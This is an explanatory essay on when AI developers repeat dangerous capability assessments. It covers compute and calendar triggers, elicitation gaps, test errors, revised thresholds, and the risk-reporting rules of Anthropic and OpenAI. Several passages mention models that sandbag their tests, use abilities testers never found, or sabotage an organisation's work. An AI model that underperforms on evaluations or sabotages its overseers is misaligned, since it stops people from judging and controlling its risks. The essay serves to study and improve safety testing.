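# When to Repeat a Dangerous Capability Assessment: Model Updates, New Elicitation Methods and Revised Frameworks

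## What a dangerous capability assessment establishes and when it goes out of date

A dangerous capability assessment is a judgement, based on tests and other evidence, of whether an AI model can do something that could cause severe harm. Companies that build the most advanced models assess them before release, and many publish the results in a system card, a report released with the model. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), its policy for handling these risks, defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

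A dangerous capability assessment covers one version of a model, tested with the methods available at the time and judged by the standard then in force. Its conclusion can go out of date as developers update the model and users find better ways to work with it, even while the system card that contains it stays online unchanged. A trigger is an event or measured change that obliges a developer to repeat all or part of an assessment. Good triggers are hard to choose because many of the changes that make an old result out of date don't alter the model itself.

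Most assessments look for the same few dangers. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), an account of current practice from an association of AI developers, lists help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, the automation of sophisticated cyberattacks, and autonomous AI research. Some developers also test whether a model can deceive people and undermine human control, fearing that it might act against its developer's wishes and resist correction. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison of twelve company policies by a research organisation that tests AI models, finds that biological weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research are the most common concerns, while only some policies cover persuasion or a model that copies itself to other servers. Automated AI research harms nobody directly, but OpenAI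 argues that a sharp acceleration of AI research could produce new risks faster than the people overseeing it can find and deal with them.

### From a feared harm to a verdict

A dangerous capability assessment starts from a threat model, an account of who might use the AI model to do what harm, and by which steps. For biological weapons, experts ask what stops an amateur from making a pathogen today. They may answer that the amateur lacks laboratory skill and so can read about a procedure but can't carry it out, or can't tell why it failed. The Frontier Model Forum calls such an obstacle a bottleneck. If a model could remove it, more people could do great harm, so the test should measure whether the model can. OpenAI's 2025 tests covered five stages, from the first idea for a weapon to the release of the agent, and included questions on topics such as troubleshooting laboratory work.

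Developers need a standard for judging a test score. A safety framework, which is a developer's published policy on severe risks, sets capability thresholds. These are levels of a dangerous capability at which the developer has committed to stronger safeguards, and they are described in words. For example, a model reaches the lower of OpenAI's two biology thresholds if it gives people with basic technical training meaningful help towards creating a known biological or chemical threat, compared with the tools of 2021. No automated test measures that directly, so the developer also picks a score at which the model may have reached the threshold. OpenAI calls this score an "indicative threshold".

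Turning a written capability threshold into a test score involves a fair amount of guesswork. The Frontier Model Forum says that deciding what score amounts to a real lowering of barriers is among the hardest parts of an assessment. One approach is to use human experts as the benchmark, and to treat the bottleneck as still in place if a novice using the model does far worse than a PhD virologist. This assumes that help is harmless if it leaves the novice below expert level.

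People then judge the results. At OpenAI, under the 2025 framework, a Safety Advisory Group reviews them and can find that the model has crossed the threshold, find that it has not, or ask for deeper research. The company's leaders make the final decision.

In an invented example used from here on, a developer gives its model 100 hacking tasks and the model solves 35. The developer had set 50% as the threshold for treating the model as dangerous, so it judges the model "below the threshold" and releases it.

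### Five things a verdict depends on

The verdict of a dangerous capability assessment applies to a specific version of the model, method of drawing out its abilities, test, scoring rule, threshold, and set of expected conditions of use. A trigger for repeating the assessment is a change in any of these that is large enough to put the verdict in doubt.

Published reports have often left out details that readers need to work out whether a later change matters. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, proposed a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests after consulting 23 experts. They want developers to state the exact model version tested, the safety measures active during the test, the elicitation techniques, the scoring method, and which results would rule a capability in or out.

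If the developer trains the model further on computer code and the new version solves 52 of the 100 tasks, the old verdict applies only to the earlier version. Jumps of this size do happen. Digital Watch's *OpenAI outlines safeguards as AI cyber capabilities advance* reports that success rates in OpenAI's capture-the-flag exercises, a kind of hacking puzzle, rose from 27% in August 2025 to 76% that November. But developers adjust their models all the time, and nobody can repeat the whole assessment after each small adjustment. The difficulty is deciding how much change justifies a new one.

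Elicitation means the methods that testers use to get a model's best performance out of it, such as prompts, tools, repeated attempts, more computation and extra training for the purpose. In the invented example, the model stays the same, but six months after release an outside researcher writes a better scaffold, the software around a model that lets it use tools, keep notes and work through many steps. With the new scaffold, the model solves 55 tasks, using an ability it had all along. The elicitation gap is the difference between what a test drew out and what the best available methods could draw out. The Frontier Model Forum warns that elicitation techniques often improve rapidly just after a release, so abilities out of reach at launch come within reach months later.

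Correcting mistakes in a test can also change the score. Suppose reviewers find that 30 of the 100 tasks are impossible because files the solver needs are missing. All 35 solved tasks are among the other 70, so the corrected score is 50%, exactly on the threshold. Changing how a test is answered or scored can also change the result. McCaslin and colleagues mention a multiple-choice test of laboratory protocols that OpenAI changed to open-ended answers to make it harder and more realistic. Scores on the two versions are not comparable. Errors can also make a score too high, as the original 35% would be if the model's training data had included the answers.

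Developers choose the threshold and revise it. If a new study finds that models scoring 30% already help amateurs break into company networks, a developer might lower its threshold to 30%. The model's earlier score of 35% would then exceed the threshold, even though the model, the method and the test haven't changed. A developer can also raise a threshold, in which case a model that needed strong safeguards may no longer require them.

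Finally, an assessment can go out of date when the conditions of use change. The developer chose its 50% threshold for a chat service, where it could watch for abuse and close a customer's account. If it then publishes the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, anybody can run the model on their own machines and retrain it. The score is still 35% and the threshold still 50%, but both apply to the chat service, which is no longer the only way to use the model. Smaller changes also matter. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) gives the examples of more powerful tools, different users and a different institutional setting. Danger can also arise before release, because a model able to act on its own might do something unforeseen inside the developer's own systems. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* accordingly assigns separate protections to research, internal use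 and public release.

The model did not improve in four of these five cases, so a rule to retest after training a stronger model would have prompted a new assessment in only one.

The sections below take the dependencies in roughly this order. They begin with changes to the model, which are the subject of most re-testing rules, whether based on computation, the calendar or legal requirements. This part also covers how to tell a significant update from a trivial one. Elicitation, faulty tests and revised thresholds come next, followed by the conditions of use, which matter most during training, inside the developer's own company and after something has gone wrong.

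### Why "none found" is weaker than "found"

A log of a model breaking into a test network shows that the model can do it. A failed attempt is weaker evidence that a model lacks the ability, because the failure may come from the model's limits but also from a poor prompt, a broken tool, too few attempts or a refusal to answer. The model could even be deliberately understating its abilities, which is usually called sandbagging. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, includes tests that still work on sandbagging models among its priorities.

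*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) explains that tests can set a lower bound on what a model is able to do but not an upper bound, because no principled method exists for telling whether the testers elicited the model's best performance. In one of its examples, a model's success rate at exploiting a type of software flaw rose from 5% to 71% with a new scaffold. OpenAI accepts this principle, writing in version 2 of its framework (April 2025) that it regards "any one-time capability elicitation in a frontier model as a lower bound". That wording may change, since Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that the company was rewriting the document.

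Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, turned the idea into a formula. Put all dangers on one scale, *y*, from mild to severe, and call the model's true level *y*ₜ. The testers run tests at many levels and report the highest level at which the model succeeded. By assumption, a test above *y*ₜ always fails, so the reported level can fall short of the true one but never exceed it. How far short it falls depends on the test sensitivity *r*(*y*), which is roughly how well the tests cover level *y*. If the model has in truth passed a threshold *y*\*, the probability that the tests miss this is

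P(missed) = exp( −∫ *r*(*u*) d*u* ), with the integral running from *y*\* to *y*ₜ.

If the sensitivity is a constant *k* over that stretch and the model is a distance *d* past the threshold, the probability that the testers miss the crossing is e^(−*kd*). They miss it 37% of the time when *kd* = 1 and 5% of the time when *kd* = 3. If there are no tests above the threshold, *k* is zero and they miss it every time, however far past the threshold the model is.

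The assumption that tests never overstate a model's level is generous. A solved task proves only that the model can solve that task, and Barnett and Thiergart themselves caution that success in one setting may not carry over to another. So a lower bound on ability does not translate directly into a minimum level of danger. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) similarly notes that chemical and biological tests generally examine single tools, while a real project might combine several AI systems, and that it is unclear whether the results overestimate or underestimate the risk.

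Barnett and Thiergart argue that a negative finding can be real evidence that people couldn't misuse a model, provided testers try harder than any attacker could and still fail to find the dangerous capability. To rule out misuse, testers need to find only what attackers could find. They have an advantage because they may have a version of the model that doesn't refuse requests, and they can retrain it specifically for the dangerous task. But Barnett and Thiergart thought that the tests of 2024 fell well short of this standard, and testers lose their advantage if somebody steals the weights. The argument doesn't apply to a misaligned model acting on its own, because the model might use abilities that no tester had found.

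The Frontier Model Forum suggests a more practical approach, which is to match the elicitation effort to what the relevant attackers could realistically manage, with some allowance for progress. Developers can make that allowance by keeping a safety margin between the measured result and the threshold, or by treating the result as valid for a limited time. This seems workable, but it limits a negative finding to a claim about certain attackers over a certain period. Margins also run out. The invented model had a 15-point margin. The corrected test used up all of it, and the new scaffold added 20 points.

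### Screening tests and full assessments

No developer could afford the complete exercise for every update, so they work in stages. A screening test is cheap, usually automated, and serves to decide whether the model needs a full assessment. The full assessment involves strong elicitation, red-teaming by experts who try to misuse the model as an attacker would, studies with human participants where needed, and a written risk judgement. OpenAI's names for the two levels of testing are Scalable Evaluations and Deep Dives. The Frontier Model Forum divides the work more finely, and in April 2025 it gave rough costs:

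| Type of assessment | What it asks | Time and expertise |
|---|---|---|
| Relative capability | Does the new model score below one that the developer has already judged safe? | Days, mostly with automated benchmarks |
| Bottleneck | Can the model do the thing that now holds attackers back? | A few days to a couple of weeks near a threshold, longer if findings need follow-up; experts in the field design tests and review results |
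| Threat simulation | Do people with the model get further through a simulated attack than people without it? | "Extremely resource intensive"; needs participants, a control group and safe stand-ins for dangerous materials |

The Frontier Model Forum doubts that threat simulations are feasible for every model, and suggests running them periodically instead. Cost, law and ethics all limit these simulations. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, comprehensive studies of how AI affects actual weapons development are rare for these reasons.

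Moving from a preliminary conclusion to a firm one can take weeks, even at a company with good reason to hurry. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company "cannot rule out" the highest level of cyber capability in its framework for Astra, a model it had not yet released. OpenAI based this conclusion on expert assessments and a few days of internal tests. After more evidence and further tests, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed on 1 September, 25 days later, that Astra had reached that level.

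Screening saves that effort only while models stay well below the threshold. The Frontier Model Forum reasons that a modest gain in score needs no follow-up when a model is far below the threshold, because even a large measurement error would not bring it close. A small gain may be significant when a model is near the threshold, and developers may prefer too many full assessments to too few, since missing a danger is worse than running an unnecessary test. Benchmarks can also miss new kinds of ability. A model that learns to help with laboratory work through images or video might deserve a thorough assessment even if its general scores are unremarkable.

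Another weakness of comparing a model with an older one is that the new verdict depends on the old one. Suppose the invented developer also sells a smaller model, which scored 30% on the same hacking test. The developer skipped the full assessment for it because the larger model had scored 35% and passed. Then the new scaffold raises the larger model's score to 55%. This removes the basis for clearing the smaller model, so the developer has to test it again, even though the model and its 30% score haven't changed.

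## Re-testing by compute multiple and by calendar

The earliest rules for repeating an assessment were based on training compute and the time since the last assessment, both of which a developer can track without running a dangerous-capability test. The first of these rules, in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (September 2023), committed the company to testing its models for the next level of danger after every fourfold increase in "effective compute", including during training, and also every three months. In remarks for the UK AI Safety Summit, Anthropic described regular testing as compute increases as one of the policy's two major components.

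Under its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, published in December 2023, OpenAI would test as often as needed to catch "any non-trivial capability change", including whenever effective compute more than doubled or there was a "major algorithmic breakthrough". In its *Frontier Safety Framework*, published in May 2024, Google DeepMind said it was "aiming to" test at every sixfold increase in effective compute and after every three months of progress in fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on chosen examples. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), which took effect that October, kept the fourfold compute threshold but lengthened the calendar interval to six months.

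These few numbers made up most of the published practice on re-testing. According to METR, of the sixteen companies that signed safety commitments at the May 2024 AI summit in Seoul, only these three had already released detailed policies.

| Policy | Compute step | Calendar interval | Safety margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, September 2023 | 4x | 3 months | 6x |
| OpenAI, December 2023 | More than 2x | "As often as needed" | No multiple given |
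| Google DeepMind, May 2024 | 6x | 3 months of fine-tuning progress | 6x, or 3 months of fine-tuning |
| Anthropic, October 2024 | 4x | 6 months of accumulated improvements | Informal forecasts |

### What effective compute measures

Training a model takes a certain number of arithmetic operations, which the developer can count. This physical compute understates progress, because better training methods get more ability out of the same number of operations. Effective compute corrects for that:

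effective compute = physical compute × algorithmic efficiency

Algorithmic efficiency compares a new training method with a fixed older one. If the new method reaches the same performance with a third of the operations, its efficiency is 3. A model trained with the new method on 5 units of physical compute therefore has an effective compute of 15 units.

Developers have to estimate efficiency by experiment. They can train a series of increasingly large models with the old method, plot performance against compute, and find how much compute the old method would need to match the new model. The answer depends on how they measure performance. In 2023 Anthropic suggested cross-entropy loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text. A year later it planned to use a weighted mix of data closer to the dangers, such as coding and science. It called the choice of method an open research question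 and said it might replace effective compute with another measure. Google DeepMind used scaling laws, formulas that predict performance from the resources spent on training, to estimate that a sixfold increase in effective compute corresponds to a model about 2 to 2.5 times larger.

The choice of measure matters because a new method can improve some abilities much more than others. For example, extra training on computer code might greatly improve a model's hacking but have little effect on how well it predicts ordinary prose, so its effective compute would barely change if measured on prose.

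### How often each rule calls for a test

Suppose that the physical compute behind leading models grows 5x a year and algorithmic efficiency grows 3x. Effective compute then grows 15x a year. If *G* is the yearly growth and *m* is the step in the rule, the number of tests per year is

*n* = ln *G* / ln *m*.

For a 4x rule this gives 2.71 / 1.39, or about two tests a year.

The efficiency figure could easily be higher. Anthropic estimated in 2024 that training compute was growing 4.2x a year and that better algorithms added a further 2.8x. Its "informal estimate" for improvements made after training, such as better fine-tuning and tools, was another 3x. Multiplied together, the three come to about 35x a year, with 8.4x from efficiency if that includes both algorithms and post-training improvements.

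| Rule | Growth of 15x a year | Growth of 35x a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2x | 3.9 tests (every 3.1 months) | 5.1 tests (every 2.3 months) |
| 4x | 2.0 tests (every 6.1 months) | 2.6 tests (every 4.7 months) |
| 6x | 1.5 tests (every 7.9 months) | 2.0 tests (every 6.0 months) |

Because the formula uses logarithms, doubling the efficiency estimate adds exactly one test a year under a 2x rule and half a test under a 4x rule. A developer can plan its yearly testing despite that much uncertainty. The uncertainty matters more when the developer has to decide whether to test a single model. If a successor is trained with twice the physical compute of the last model assessed, and the new training methods are 3x as efficient, effective compute has grown 6x and the 4x rule requires a test. If the methods are only 1.5x as efficient, effective compute has grown 3x and the rule doesn't require one, so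 the developer, which both makes the estimate and pays for the test, could save money by choosing the lower figure.

The calendar interval was meant to account for improvements in elicitation, which Anthropic said it counted in months because it could not measure their effect more precisely. A date is also easier to check than effective compute. But a fixed interval takes no account of how fast models are improving. One of the dangers listed in Anthropic's 2024 policy was AI development accelerating to roughly 1,000x growth in effective compute a year. At that rate, a 4x rule would require about five tests a year, while a six-month rule alone would let effective compute grow about 32-fold between tests.

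### The safety margin between tests

A model that is tested only at intervals may become dangerous between tests. In 2023, Anthropic tried to address this by designing tests to give a warning at the level of ability a model would reach with a sixth of the effective compute needed to become dangerous.

Suppose a model becomes dangerous at 600 units of effective compute, and the test should give a warning from 100 units upwards, a sixfold safety margin. In the worst case, the developer tests at 99 units, finds nothing, and next tests at four times that, or 396 units. The second test gives a warning, and effective compute can still grow by a factor of about 1.5 (600/396) before the model becomes dangerous. In general, this remaining factor is the safety margin divided by the factor by which effective compute grows between tests.

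Anthropic wanted the gap between 4x and 6x so that training could continue while the evaluators worked. If effective compute grows 15x a year, it takes about eight weeks to go from 4x to 6x, and at 35x a year it takes about six. A single training run can move much faster than the yearly trend. A 90-day run that adds compute at a steady rate and ends with 24 times the compute of the last model tested passes the 4x mark on day 15 and the 6x mark about a week later.

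Google DeepMind's plan had no such room if its margin was exactly 6x, because its step was also 6x. In the worst case, the warning would come just as the model reached the threshold. *DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is weak and unambitious*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes the margin as "at least 6x". A margin above 6x would have left some time to respond.

Under Anthropic's 2023 policy, if a model triggered a warning and the safeguards for the next level weren't ready, the company would pause training and analyse the risk. If the model had already passed the next level, the company would immediately lock down access to the weights, and senior staff would decide whether to delete them. If the analysis showed that the warning had come too early, with a real margin larger than 6x and a safe model, the company would write new tests and amend its policy before resuming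 training.

This works only if the developer knows what test score a model will get when its effective compute is still a factor of six below the dangerous level. The developer can predict that only if ability grows smoothly and predictably with effective compute. The hypothetical developer from the previous section has a model that solves 35 of 100 hacking tasks, with a threshold of 50. If every doubling of effective compute adds 5 solved tasks, the model is three doublings, or 8x, away from the threshold, and a 4x rule will trigger another test in time. If every doubling adds 10 tasks, the distance is only 2.8x, and the model will cross the threshold before the next test is due. The developer can't tell which is true from a single score of 35, and needs results from several models of different sizes.

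Even a well-measured trend can change abruptly, because steady improvement on each step of a task can sharply raise the success rate for the whole task. If an attack has ten steps that must all succeed, a model that gets each step right 80% of the time completes the attack in 11% of attempts, while one that gets each step right 95% of the time completes it in 60%. In *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on OpenAI's beta framework, thezvi raises a related concern, that the biggest danger of learning from gradual deployment is failing to anticipate what happens when "something discontinuous happens".

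### Anthropic's review of its first year

When Anthropic issued its new policy in October 2024, it also published a review of its compliance with the old one. The company had finished its latest tests three days after the three-month deadline. Some tests had lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as best-of-N, in which the model makes several attempts and testers keep the best, and chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model writes out its reasoning before it answers. In one domain, evaluators had not designed the tests to establish the 6x margin. The company had also replaced the policy's placeholder tasks for testing autonomy without amending the policy, although the text could be read as requiring an amendment first.

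Anthropic judged that all of these lapses posed minimal risk. It thought that leaving out the techniques was unlikely to have hidden much ability, and that the new autonomy tasks were a stronger test than the old ones. For the margin, it had relied on observation and rough predictions because its methods could not produce confident ones. It considered this acceptable while capabilities were improving fairly smoothly with scale, but conceded that it might need quantitative predictions later.

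The new policy replaced the 6x margin with informal forecasts of how much further training and better elicitation might raise the results before the next round of tests. Anthropic explained that the science of evaluations was not mature enough to support a precise figure. It also doubled the three-month interval between tests, which it said had forced its teams to prioritize frequent testing over more thorough tests and better methods. The late tests were an example of this conflict, since the teams had used the extra three days to refine their elicitation.

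This argument has considerable merit. If four rushed rounds all leave out chain-of-thought prompting, they are likely to miss the same ability each time, and two careful rounds could well find more.

But a delay of three days is a weak reason to add three months to the testing interval. Anthropic could have hired more evaluators, or kept a quarterly screening test and moved only the full assessment to every six months. Its 2023 policy already allowed evaluators to begin with something as simple as a multiple-choice test and go further only if the model did well. The 2024 policy did provide for preliminary assessments of new and existing models, but only "as needed", with no fixed interval.

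Anthropic's own growth estimates are also a reason to doubt the longer interval. If improvements after training are equivalent to a 3x increase in effective compute each year, they multiply it by about 1.3 in three months and 1.7 in six. A model just short of both the 4x step and the time limit could have gained up to 5.3x since its last assessment under the old three-month interval, and 6.9x under the new six-month one. The old 6x margin would have covered only the first figure. The 3x rate is a guess, so this calculation shows only that the longer interval was hard to reconcile with the margin Anthropic had thought necessary a year earlier. In 2023 Anthropic had also expected to test more often as the risks grew, perhaps at every doubling of effective compute.

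Anthropic's argument about quality supports running fewer full assessments, but it doesn't justify also dropping a low-effort test every three months. Anthropic still deserves some credit for the review, because few companies publish a list of their own missed commitments.

### Gains that training compute doesn't capture

Compute rules were designed for a period when developers improved models mainly by putting more compute into pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, in which the model learns to predict text. Other methods that have since become important weaken the link between compute and ability.

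In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. This can greatly improve its performance at mathematics or programming, with much less computation than pretraining a new model requires. Anthropic's 2024 policy defines effective compute by comparing pretrained models, and the company planned to track it during pretraining. The six-month rule would therefore have covered gains from later reinforcement learning, even if they had arrived within weeks.

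Distillation trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one. The small model can gain much of the larger one's ability with a fraction of the computation, so a rule based on physical compute would rank it far too low. The risk is modest when the developer has thoroughly assessed the larger model and treats the small one as equally dangerous, but greater when an outsider does the distilling, because the developer's records of training compute don't cover the copy. Anthropic dropped protection against such distillation from its basic security standard in 2024, reasoning that models under that standard hadn't reached harmful thresholds, but it remained concerned about distillation of more capable models.

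A user can apply more computation at run time, without any training, by letting a model reason for longer or by running it many times and keeping the best result. If a model succeeds at a task in 5% of attempts, and the attempts are independent, it has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 attempts. Repeated attempts help most where success is easy to recognise, as in hacking, where an attacker can see whether a break-in has worked. The absence of best-of-N tests from Anthropic's review matters because those tests were meant to measure this kind of gain.

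Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI and computing, estimated in September 2025 that OpenAI's GPT-5 had probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, released about six months before it. OpenAI had not published the figures. GPT-5 was nevertheless the more capable model, and a rule that counted only physical compute would not have required a new assessment for it.

A rule based on effective compute could have required a new assessment of GPT-5, but only if the efficiency estimate was accurate. If, for illustration, GPT-5 had used half as much physical compute as GPT-4.5, its training would have had to be at least eight times as efficient to reach the 4x threshold. The developer could estimate that efficiency only by measuring what the new model can do, which amounts to running a screening test and converting the score into units of compute. Anthropic's 2024 policy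 was close to this. It required a full assessment when a model was "notably more performant on automated tests in risk-relevant domains", and defined "notably" as 4x in effective compute.

### What was lost when the numbers went

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), published that February, dropped the sixfold step and the three-month interval. The company now intended to test its most powerful models "regularly", along with any that might show an exceptional increase in capabilities. It could test more often, or set its tests to warn earlier, if progress was too fast for the safety margin. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), published that May, still had the rule of 4x or six months. In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote the whole policy around published reports on the risks of its models. The next section covers the current rules.

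The compute multiples were probably the smaller loss. They depended on an efficiency figure that outsiders couldn't check, and they poorly reflected gains from reinforcement learning or run-time computation. Anthropic had been unable to show that its tests provided the 6x margin in every domain, so by removing the margin it withdrew a claim it couldn't fully support. But the margin had at least required the company to say how far its models were from danger, which was how the missing evidence came to light.

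The case for keeping the calendar limits is stronger. They didn't depend on a theory of how ability grows with compute, and an outsider who knew the test dates could check whether a developer had kept to them. A promise to test "regularly" sets no deadline that anyone can check, but Anthropic's policy specified a date, so the company could report that it was three days late.

Developers reasonably object that fixed numbers go out of date and can direct effort to the wrong tests. One response, in Anthropic's 2024 policy, was to let the official in charge of the policy order a full assessment before either limit was reached. The official could also hold further training to less than the usual 4x if a model had come out just below a threshold. The fixed limits still set the longest permitted wait between assessments.

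## What company policies and laws now require

Most current rules on when to repeat an assessment depend on the developer's judgement, whereas older rules used a compute multiple. A developer has to act when it finds that a model is "significantly more capable" or "substantially modified", or that something has "materially undermined" its reasons for thinking the model safe. None of the rules defines these phrases numerically. Calendar limits have lasted better than compute multiples, and both Anthropic's policy and the European Union's rules include a six-month limit. But that limit applies to reports, so a company may be able to meet it without running new dangerous capability tests.

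GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI policy, writes in its commentary *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that companies' voluntary frameworks served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. California now requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it, so the wording of a company's own triggers for repeating an assessment can have legal force.

### Anthropic's risk reports

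Under version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect on 8 July 2026, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, but not with each new model. The report covers every model the public can use. It also covers models that only Anthropic's staff use if the company judges that they could pose significantly greater risks than the models in an earlier report. This judgement considers the risks from automated research and from "high-stakes misalignment", in which a model with wide access to an important organisation's systems sabotages its work. An internal model that does large-scale, fully autonomous research is always included.

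Each report describes the situation on a coverage date up to 30 days before publication. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the August report came out on the 14th and covered the period to 15 July, so Anthropic used the full 30 days. If the next report came out six months later, on 14 February 2027, a model that entered internal use on 16 July could go seven months without appearing in a regular report.

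Anthropic's policy also requires it to publish a risk analysis when it releases a model that it considers "significantly more capable" than every model whose risks it has already analysed in public. For an internal model, it has 30 days to publish an analysis from when it determines that the model's misalignment or automated-research risks could significantly exceed those of all the models already analysed. The policy sets no limit on how long that determination can take, so staff could use a model daily for months before the 30 days began.

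The rule compares a new model with models "already analysed", so a developer that analyses every small update may never trigger it. Suppose the invented developer from earlier, whose model solves 35 of 100 hacking tasks, treats a 10-point rise as significant and releases updates that score 41, 47 and 53. If it publishes nothing about the first update, the second is 12 points above the last model analysed and needs an analysis. If it publishes a short analysis with every release, no step is larger than 6 points and the rule never applies, even though the third update passes the developer's threshold of 50. An analysis in a system card counts, and Anthropic's policy lists the required contents only for Risk Reports, so several thin analyses could replace one thorough one.

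Anthropic's experts assess the risks and draft each Risk Report, and colleagues look for weaknesses. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, then approve it and inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that elects some of the directors. The board and the trust must also give approval if the case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that Anthropic's models add little to the risks other developers already create.

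The policy doesn't specify which tests the company must run. Anthropic writes that it cannot yet say in detail beforehand which evaluations will determine whether a model has passed a threshold. It must set out the evaluations and other evidence it considered for each model in a Risk Report, but it may analyse similar models as a group if it justifies the grouping. In the misalignment part of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026), all models other than the two most important get about a page. The 2024 policy's triggers called for a comprehensive assessment, whereas the current ones call for a published argument, and the company decides how much new testing to do to support it.

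Anthropic had no plans to release Model 2, one of the two models at the centre of the August report, but staff used it "heavily", according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), and it was noticeably better at many internal tasks. A rule that covered only public models would not have applied to it. Anthropic also disclosed in the report that it had processed 133 million exchanges with contractors over eleven months with its bioweapon filters off, as The Next Web noted. Neither of the extra rules would have led to this disclosure, because they apply only to new models that are more capable or riskier. A report due on a fixed date can include problems that nobody thought to define as triggers.

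Outside review has been useful but slow. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), evaluators with access to non-public data agreed that the catastrophic risks from the models as of 15 July were low. But they thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR published the review on 5 November, 113 days after the 15 July coverage date.

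Five days later, Anthropic told investors that it had met its threshold for AI research that doubles the pace of progress. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, quotes the filing, in which the company says it decided this "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated the day before the filing, the company had concluded that this model did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner points out that both can be true, because the system card is about a single model and the filing is about where the company's research is heading.

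An outside review is compulsory when a Risk Report has significant redactions and covers a model that has crossed that threshold. It is unclear whether this requirement applies if the company has crossed the threshold but no single model has. Anthropic's trust can ask for a review even when none is required. The wording may change soon, since Anthropic is considering updating the policy to preserve human control over the development of its models, according to UA.News' *Anthropic may near AI self-improvement threshold*.

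### OpenAI's two frameworks

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, in its version of April 2025, applies to "any new or updated deployment" with a plausible chance of reaching a capability threshold, unless an existing Safeguards Report already deals with the risks. A Safeguards Report describes the protections around a model and the evidence that they work. OpenAI gives four examples of deployments that the framework covers:

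- every frontier model it plans to release
- AI agents that substantially advance the state of the art, including significant ones that only its own staff use
- significant changes in how people can use an existing model, such as letting customers fine-tune it or publishing its weights
- small updates and distilled models with "unexpectedly significant increases in capability"

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group settles doubtful cases, and every covered model goes through the automated screening tests before deployment. The framework sets no other deadline and doesn't require OpenAI to repeat the tests on an unchanged model after any set interval.

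The exception for existing safeguards removes a lot of repeat testing. Once OpenAI has treated a model as High risk in biology and added safeguards, an improved version needs a new biology assessment only if it might reach the next level, Critical, or if the old report no longer fits. This is sensible if the safeguards work equally well on the new version, but it can still miss an increase in risk. If the safeguards stop 95% of harmful requests, for example, the 5% that get through become more dangerous as the model's answers improve, even if the model stays below Critical.

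An earlier result can also apply to a new version of a model. If OpenAI distils, fine-tunes or quantizes a model that was below the High threshold (quantizing means storing the model's numbers less precisely, to save memory), the new version ordinarily needs no extra safety measures unless there is reason to believe that its capability has increased significantly. But the developer usually learns about such an increase by testing, and can only tell that it is "unexpectedly" large by comparing a measurement with an earlier forecast.

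Running quick automated tests on every update would show whether it had made the model more capable. OpenAI explains in *Updating our Preparedness Framework* that advances in reasoning let it improve models more often, sometimes without a major new training run, and that it built its automated tests for more frequent use. But the framework requires these tests only for models it covers, and whether it covers a small update depends on how much the update increased the model's capabilities, which is what the tests would reveal.

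On 28 May, OpenAI (2026) published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets its legal obligations in California and the European Union. It is separate from the *Preparedness Framework*, which OpenAI says remains the foundation of its approach. The new framework has three rules on repeating assessments.

For models under the EU's AI Act, OpenAI carries out a new risk assessment and updates the model's report as appropriate if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined the basis for accepting the model's risks. Its examples are further training that materially changes what the model can do, new uses or integrations that materially raise the risk, and a serious incident.

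OpenAI also decides every six months whether to update the reports on its most capable models. It considers an update unnecessary if the model's capabilities have not materially changed since the last one, if OpenAI plans to release a more capable model within a month, or if the model counts as "similarly safe or safer" under the European rules explained below.

The exemption for an imminent release depends on a planned release, which may be delayed. OpenAI, for example, has held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. If a company skipped updating a report because a new model was due in three weeks, and then held that model back, the old report would stay out of date. The framework has no provision for this. An easy fix would be to make the update due on the day the planned release is delayed.

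The remaining rule concerns "light touch" evaluations, which help OpenAI decide whether a model needs more safeguards or an updated report. OpenAI "may from time to time" run them at trigger points that "may include" the release of an updated model or a reason to believe that a model's risks have materially changed. Because the wording makes both the evaluations and the triggers optional, nobody could show that OpenAI had broken this rule.

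The best idea in the document, from its part on safeguards, is that OpenAI records why it considers the risks of each covered model acceptable, including "reasonably foreseeable conditions under which the justification may no longer hold". OpenAI therefore writes down what would trigger a reassessment of that model before anything goes wrong. The invented developer might write that its verdict stops holding if any scaffold solves more than 45 of the 100 tasks, or if the developer publishes the weights. If somebody then built a scaffold that solved 55, the developer couldn't easily argue that the change was immaterial. OpenAI doesn't promise to publish these conditions, which is a pity, because publishing them would let outsiders watch for them too.

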